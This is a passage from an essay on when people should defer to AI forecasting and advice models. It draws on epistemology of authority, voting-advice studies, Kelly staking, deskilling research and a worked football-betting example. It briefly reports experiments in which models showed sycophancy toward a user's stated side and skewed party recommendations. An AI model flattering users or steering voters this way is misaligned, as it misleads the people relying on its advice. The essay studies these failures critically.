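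She should adopt the model's forecast outright, even if she has no bias. But when her errors were unrelated to the model's, the best weight on the model's forecast was 0.76, so ignoring her own forecast would have made her less accurate.

Grundmann argues for a similar restriction in *Preemptive Authority*. Suppose a pupil learns that Einstein made a claim about simultaneity that conflicts with her everyday experience. Einstein has almost certainly considered that experience already, so she would count it twice if she adjusted his conclusion to allow for it. Grundmann concludes that an expert's judgment pre-empts only the reasons that the expert has presumably considered, so the pupil may still use a new observation of her own.

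Lackey defends the rival total-evidence view, on which an expert's testimony is always one more piece of evidence. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, whose testimony jurors weigh against everything else they have heard. She objects that pre-emption would make it rational for a cult member to believe whatever the cult's leader teaches, and that it gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. She adds that people who later reject their authority may find that they have gathered no evidence of their own. Against Raz's argument, she points out that following an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful could work better than always following it.

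Grundmann replies that true claims can also seem obviously false. A rope 12 metres longer than the equator could circle the Earth about 1.9 metres off the ground, though most people expect almost no gap. A layperson who finds this absurd has learned that her intuition is wrong. She can still reject an expert's claim for reasons outside the expert's method, for example because most other experts disagree.

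### A hopeful fan and an informed one

If the fan is hopeful but has no special news, one of Lackey's own examples suggests that she should adopt the model's forecast. In it, someone who is bad at recognising sexism has a colleague who is good at it. The person will do better to take the colleague's word than to treat it as one piece of evidence among her own unreliable beliefs, partly because sexism may also affect how she weighs the evidence. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that a biased person who keeps deliberating may rationalise the advice away.

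A defender of total evidence can answer that a record of forecasts 15 points too high counts as evidence and hope does not, so someone who weighed everything properly would end up close to the model. But the hopes that produced the fan's 70% will also affect how she weighs the evidence. Lackey's exception for doubtful claims makes this worse, because a fan will find an unwelcome forecast doubtful. For her, pre-emption is the safer procedure, even if total evidence is the right standard for judging the result.

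Now suppose she knows that the opponents' leading scorer is injured, but the model's data doesn't include the injury. If she follows the model every time, as Zagzebski recommends, she ignores a good reason to change the forecast. Grundmann's version lets her use it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) reaches nearly the same rule from the total-evidence side. Lange argues that a person should defer to a reliable AI system unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

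The two views still differ over evidence that the fan and the model share, such as last month's results. Lackey would have the fan weigh it again, and Grundmann would not. Grundmann's advice is better here, since the radiologists who treated a classifier's prediction as independent of their own reading made the mistake he describes. Lange warns that because AI systems have impressive records, users may assume that the system has already taken into account information they have, such as the injury.

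### Can a model be an authority?

These arguments were about human experts, and philosophers disagree about whether they extend to AI. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Rico Hauswald holds that a model can be an authority in a functional sense, because the knowledge gap, the opacity and the deference resemble those found with human authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and rejects the idea that accuracy alone obliges people to rely on them. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori answer a similar objection by arguing that a model needn't be an expert to be a source of authority and trust. They also think that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

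Little is at stake in a football forecast. A fan can have good reason to prefer bookmakers' odds to her own forecast, even though odds don't understand football, but she needs a record of their accuracy on similar questions. Lange thinks few current systems meet the full requirements for authority, which include continuing checks on reliability and ways for users to notice when deference is no longer justified. The best forecasting systems now have a public record of accuracy, but an ordinary chatbot usually has none for questions about a minor league.

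### What one values

Raz limits authority in a way that matters more for values than for forecasts. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) explains that an authority must meet two conditions. First, people must act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. But if the decision is an important exercise of her autonomy, the second condition may fail, even if the board would decide more wisely.

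How much a fan's loyalty is worth to her and which policies a voter cares about most seem to be matters of this second kind. But people can be badly wrong about what they value. The England supporters in the Warwick experiment misjudged how a bet against their team would feel, and a voter may support a party out of habit without noticing that it opposes most of what she wants. A model given every manifesto might match her to a party better than she could herself. Placani also notes that there may be no common measure for the value of a better decision and the value of making one's own, so Raz's condition doesn't settle the question.

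Much of this objection concerns facts. The voter can learn from a model which parties oppose a tax, and the fan can learn how other people felt after hedging. Either may then change her mind about what matters. She can use these facts and still decide for herself how much each thing matters.

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, show what can happen when a model makes that decision for her. In the week before Japan's general election of February 2026, they sent 36,300 queries from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each voter had a sex, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also named one of 12 issues as their most important and gave a left- or right-leaning opinion on it. The models had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

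Opinions changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while personal characteristics changed them by 7 points at most. Supporting a constitutional amendment raised the chance of a recommendation for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 points. Opposing it raised the Communist Party's chance by 37 to 98 points, although two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, opposed the amendment just as firmly. Four of the most powerful models available in March showed the same pattern.

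When the voter gave no opinion, three of the five models recommended the Liberal Democrats 41% to 50% of the time, and four recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time, so the shift toward the Communists was not a general lean to the left. Miyazaki and Hall attribute it to the available sources, because the Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI search tools, while major newspapers have tried to block them. Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since xAI's Grok models relied more on national newspapers than on party websites and still showed the largest shifts toward the Communists.

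The study's design also contributed, because the instructions told the model to name a single party. A voter who opposes the amendment has given no reason to prefer the Communists to Reiwa, so the model had to supply one. A better adviser would list the parties that share her view and ask what else she cares about. In Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, Hall treats translating a voter's values into advice as a separate problem from the quality of the sources. The study used invented voters, so it can't show how many real people would have followed the advice.

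Giving the model more opinions may not be enough. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, describes a Danish study in which models advised invented voters who had been assigned political candidates' answers to an election questionnaire. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The favoured parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so this too is more than a lean to one side. The models worked from their training data, so an open party website can't fully explain these results.

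### How much risk to bear

A probability doesn't determine how much to bet. The choice between the two investment funds didn't depend on attitudes to risk, but most real decisions do. Suppose the fan has $1,000 in savings and a sound forecast that she has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of bets at even odds. Under the Kelly criterion, a staking rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, she would stake 2p − 1 of her current money each time, where p is her chance of winning. With p at 55%, that is 10%. If she wins 55 of 100 bets, she ends up with about $1,650. If the true chance was 50% and she wins 50, she ends up with about $605.

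A model's recommendation of the 10% stake suits her only if she wants growth and can tolerate large losses along the way. Someone who needs the $1,000 for rent should not bet it, even if the forecast is excellent.

People could keep the final say over risk even though they handle it inconsistently. A fan who would never normally bet $100 might do so after three losses, to win her money back. A model that never gets upset could choose better stakes for her, but it could also help by just reminding her of a limit she set when she was calm. That limit would still reflect how much she was willing to lose.

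### Whether one knows enough to answer

A person who keeps the decision to say "I don't know" may use it badly. She might suspend judgment when a reliable model has a good answer, or claim to be uncertain only when she dislikes the answer. If a model has a long record, that record may also be a better guide than her own judgment to how often its forecasts of a given kind are right. It seems perverse to ignore that record and rely on a feeling of ignorance.

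But the decision also depends on how much a wrong answer would lose, and the model may not have that information. In the film experiments, a 50% chance of being right was enough to break even. If a wrong answer loses three times what a right one earns, breaking even takes a 75% chance. The fan can accept the model's estimate of its own reliability and still set the threshold herself. She might bet with friends on thin evidence that she would never risk her savings on. Under Lange's rule about conflicting sources, if two equally good models give her team a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, their disagreement gives her a reason to hold back that neither forecast would have given her alone.

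### The skill to check the adviser

Lange's conditions for deference require someone who can recognise when those conditions fail, and people may lose that ability if they always defer. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

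The doctors were experienced, so this looks like a loss of skill. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed at the same time. It also compared only examinations without AI, so it doesn't show that patients fared worse overall.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 senior students at the University of Victoria who used AI while designing and building software in teams for a semester. In surveys and focus groups, some students said they first handed design decisions to AI, then ended up with code they could no longer evaluate, which made them depend on AI even more. Others, who kept or regained control, had AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it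 to explain the result. These students also knew more about the technologies involved, or had set out to learn about them.

These are students' accounts, and Cassee and colleagues did not measure skill or include a class that worked without AI. The accounts still suggest that checking depends on knowing the subject, so resolving to be careful may not be enough.

Still, people have given up many skills without regret. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and a fan who spends hours each week practising forecasting when a model does it better may be wasting her time. She can check the model's record without any skill at forecasting, because she only has to compare its probabilities with results or odds. She does need to follow the team to notice that the model has missed an injury, but that takes much less skill than forecasting a whole match, and a supporter will probably do it anyway. A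 doctor who must be able to work when the AI fails needs to keep far more skill.

### Four working rules

Writing down her own forecast before she sees the model's could help the fan keep these judgments without keeping her bias. This keeps her forecast independent and gives her a record to learn from. Berger and colleagues' results give the habit some indirect support, but nobody has tested it with partisans. A fan may also become attached to a number once she has written it down. To avoid this, she can set her number aside and start from the model's when she makes her final forecast, as some of Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants did.

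Asking without naming one's side has better support, because similar changes reduced sycophancy in experiments by Dubois and colleagues and by Christian and Mazor. Those experiments tested only what the models wrote. We can still only infer whether fans who ask this way make better forecasts.

The rule that a person should override the model only for a fact she can name rests mainly on Grundmann's and Lange's arguments. Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment also supports it, but the participants had no team to favour. A fan can usually name some fact in her team's favour, so before she sees the forecast she should write down which facts she would count and roughly how much each is worth. She should also look for unwelcome facts that the model has missed, though nobody has tested either addition to the rule.

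Finally, she can keep score of both forecasts. Immediate feedback seemed to help people in tasks with clear answers, but the NFL fans stayed biased through a whole season of results. One reason may be that results are so noisy. In the earlier example, the model's Brier score is better than the fan's by 0.0325 − 0.01 = 0.0225 on average. For evenly matched teams, the difference in a single match typically varies by about 0.21 around that average. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, she would need this many matches:

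(2 × 0.21 / 0.0225)² ≈ 350

That is more than nine seasons of 38 matches. Comparing both forecasts with bookmakers' odds is far quicker.

### One match from start to finish

On Friday evening, the fan writes down a 70% chance that her team will win on Saturday. Over the last 20 matches, her forecasts have averaged 15 percentage points above the odds. She also notes that the opponents' leading scorer was ruled out an hour ago, and guesses that this raises her team's chances by 10 points.

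She opens a new conversation with memory turned off, names the two teams, and asks for the probability of each result and the team news behind it. The model gives her team a 40% chance of winning. Its news dates from Thursday and doesn't mention the injury, so she can name a fact it lacked. Instead of adding her own 10 points, she starts another conversation, describes the injury in neutral words, and gets 45%. She may have overestimated the injury's importance because it was good news.

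The bookmaker now offers 2.10 on her team, 3.40 on a draw and 3.50 on the opponents. Without the profit margin, that gives her team a 45% chance. The model may have used the same odds, but the agreement between its figure and the bookmaker's gives her no reason to avoid using them. If the odds had implied 60%, she would have looked for the cause of the difference before using either figure. She settles on 45%. Subtracting her usual 15 points from her own forecast and averaging the result with the model's first forecast would have given 47.5%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

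If her team had a 70% chance of winning, a $10 bet would earn her an average of $4.70. At 45%, it loses an average of 55 cents. The model has corrected a false belief about the bet, but it can't determine whether a more exciting afternoon is worth 55 cents to her. She decides it is, and bets $10 because that was already her weekly limit on losses. She doesn't consider betting on the opponents, whatever the odds.

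Her team wins. Her first forecast scores 0.09 and her final one 0.30, but that is no reason to trust the first again. She records the 25-point gap between her 70% and the bookmaker's 45%, which raises her average gap over 21 matches to about 15.5 points. She will need that average if she ever has to forecast a match without a model.
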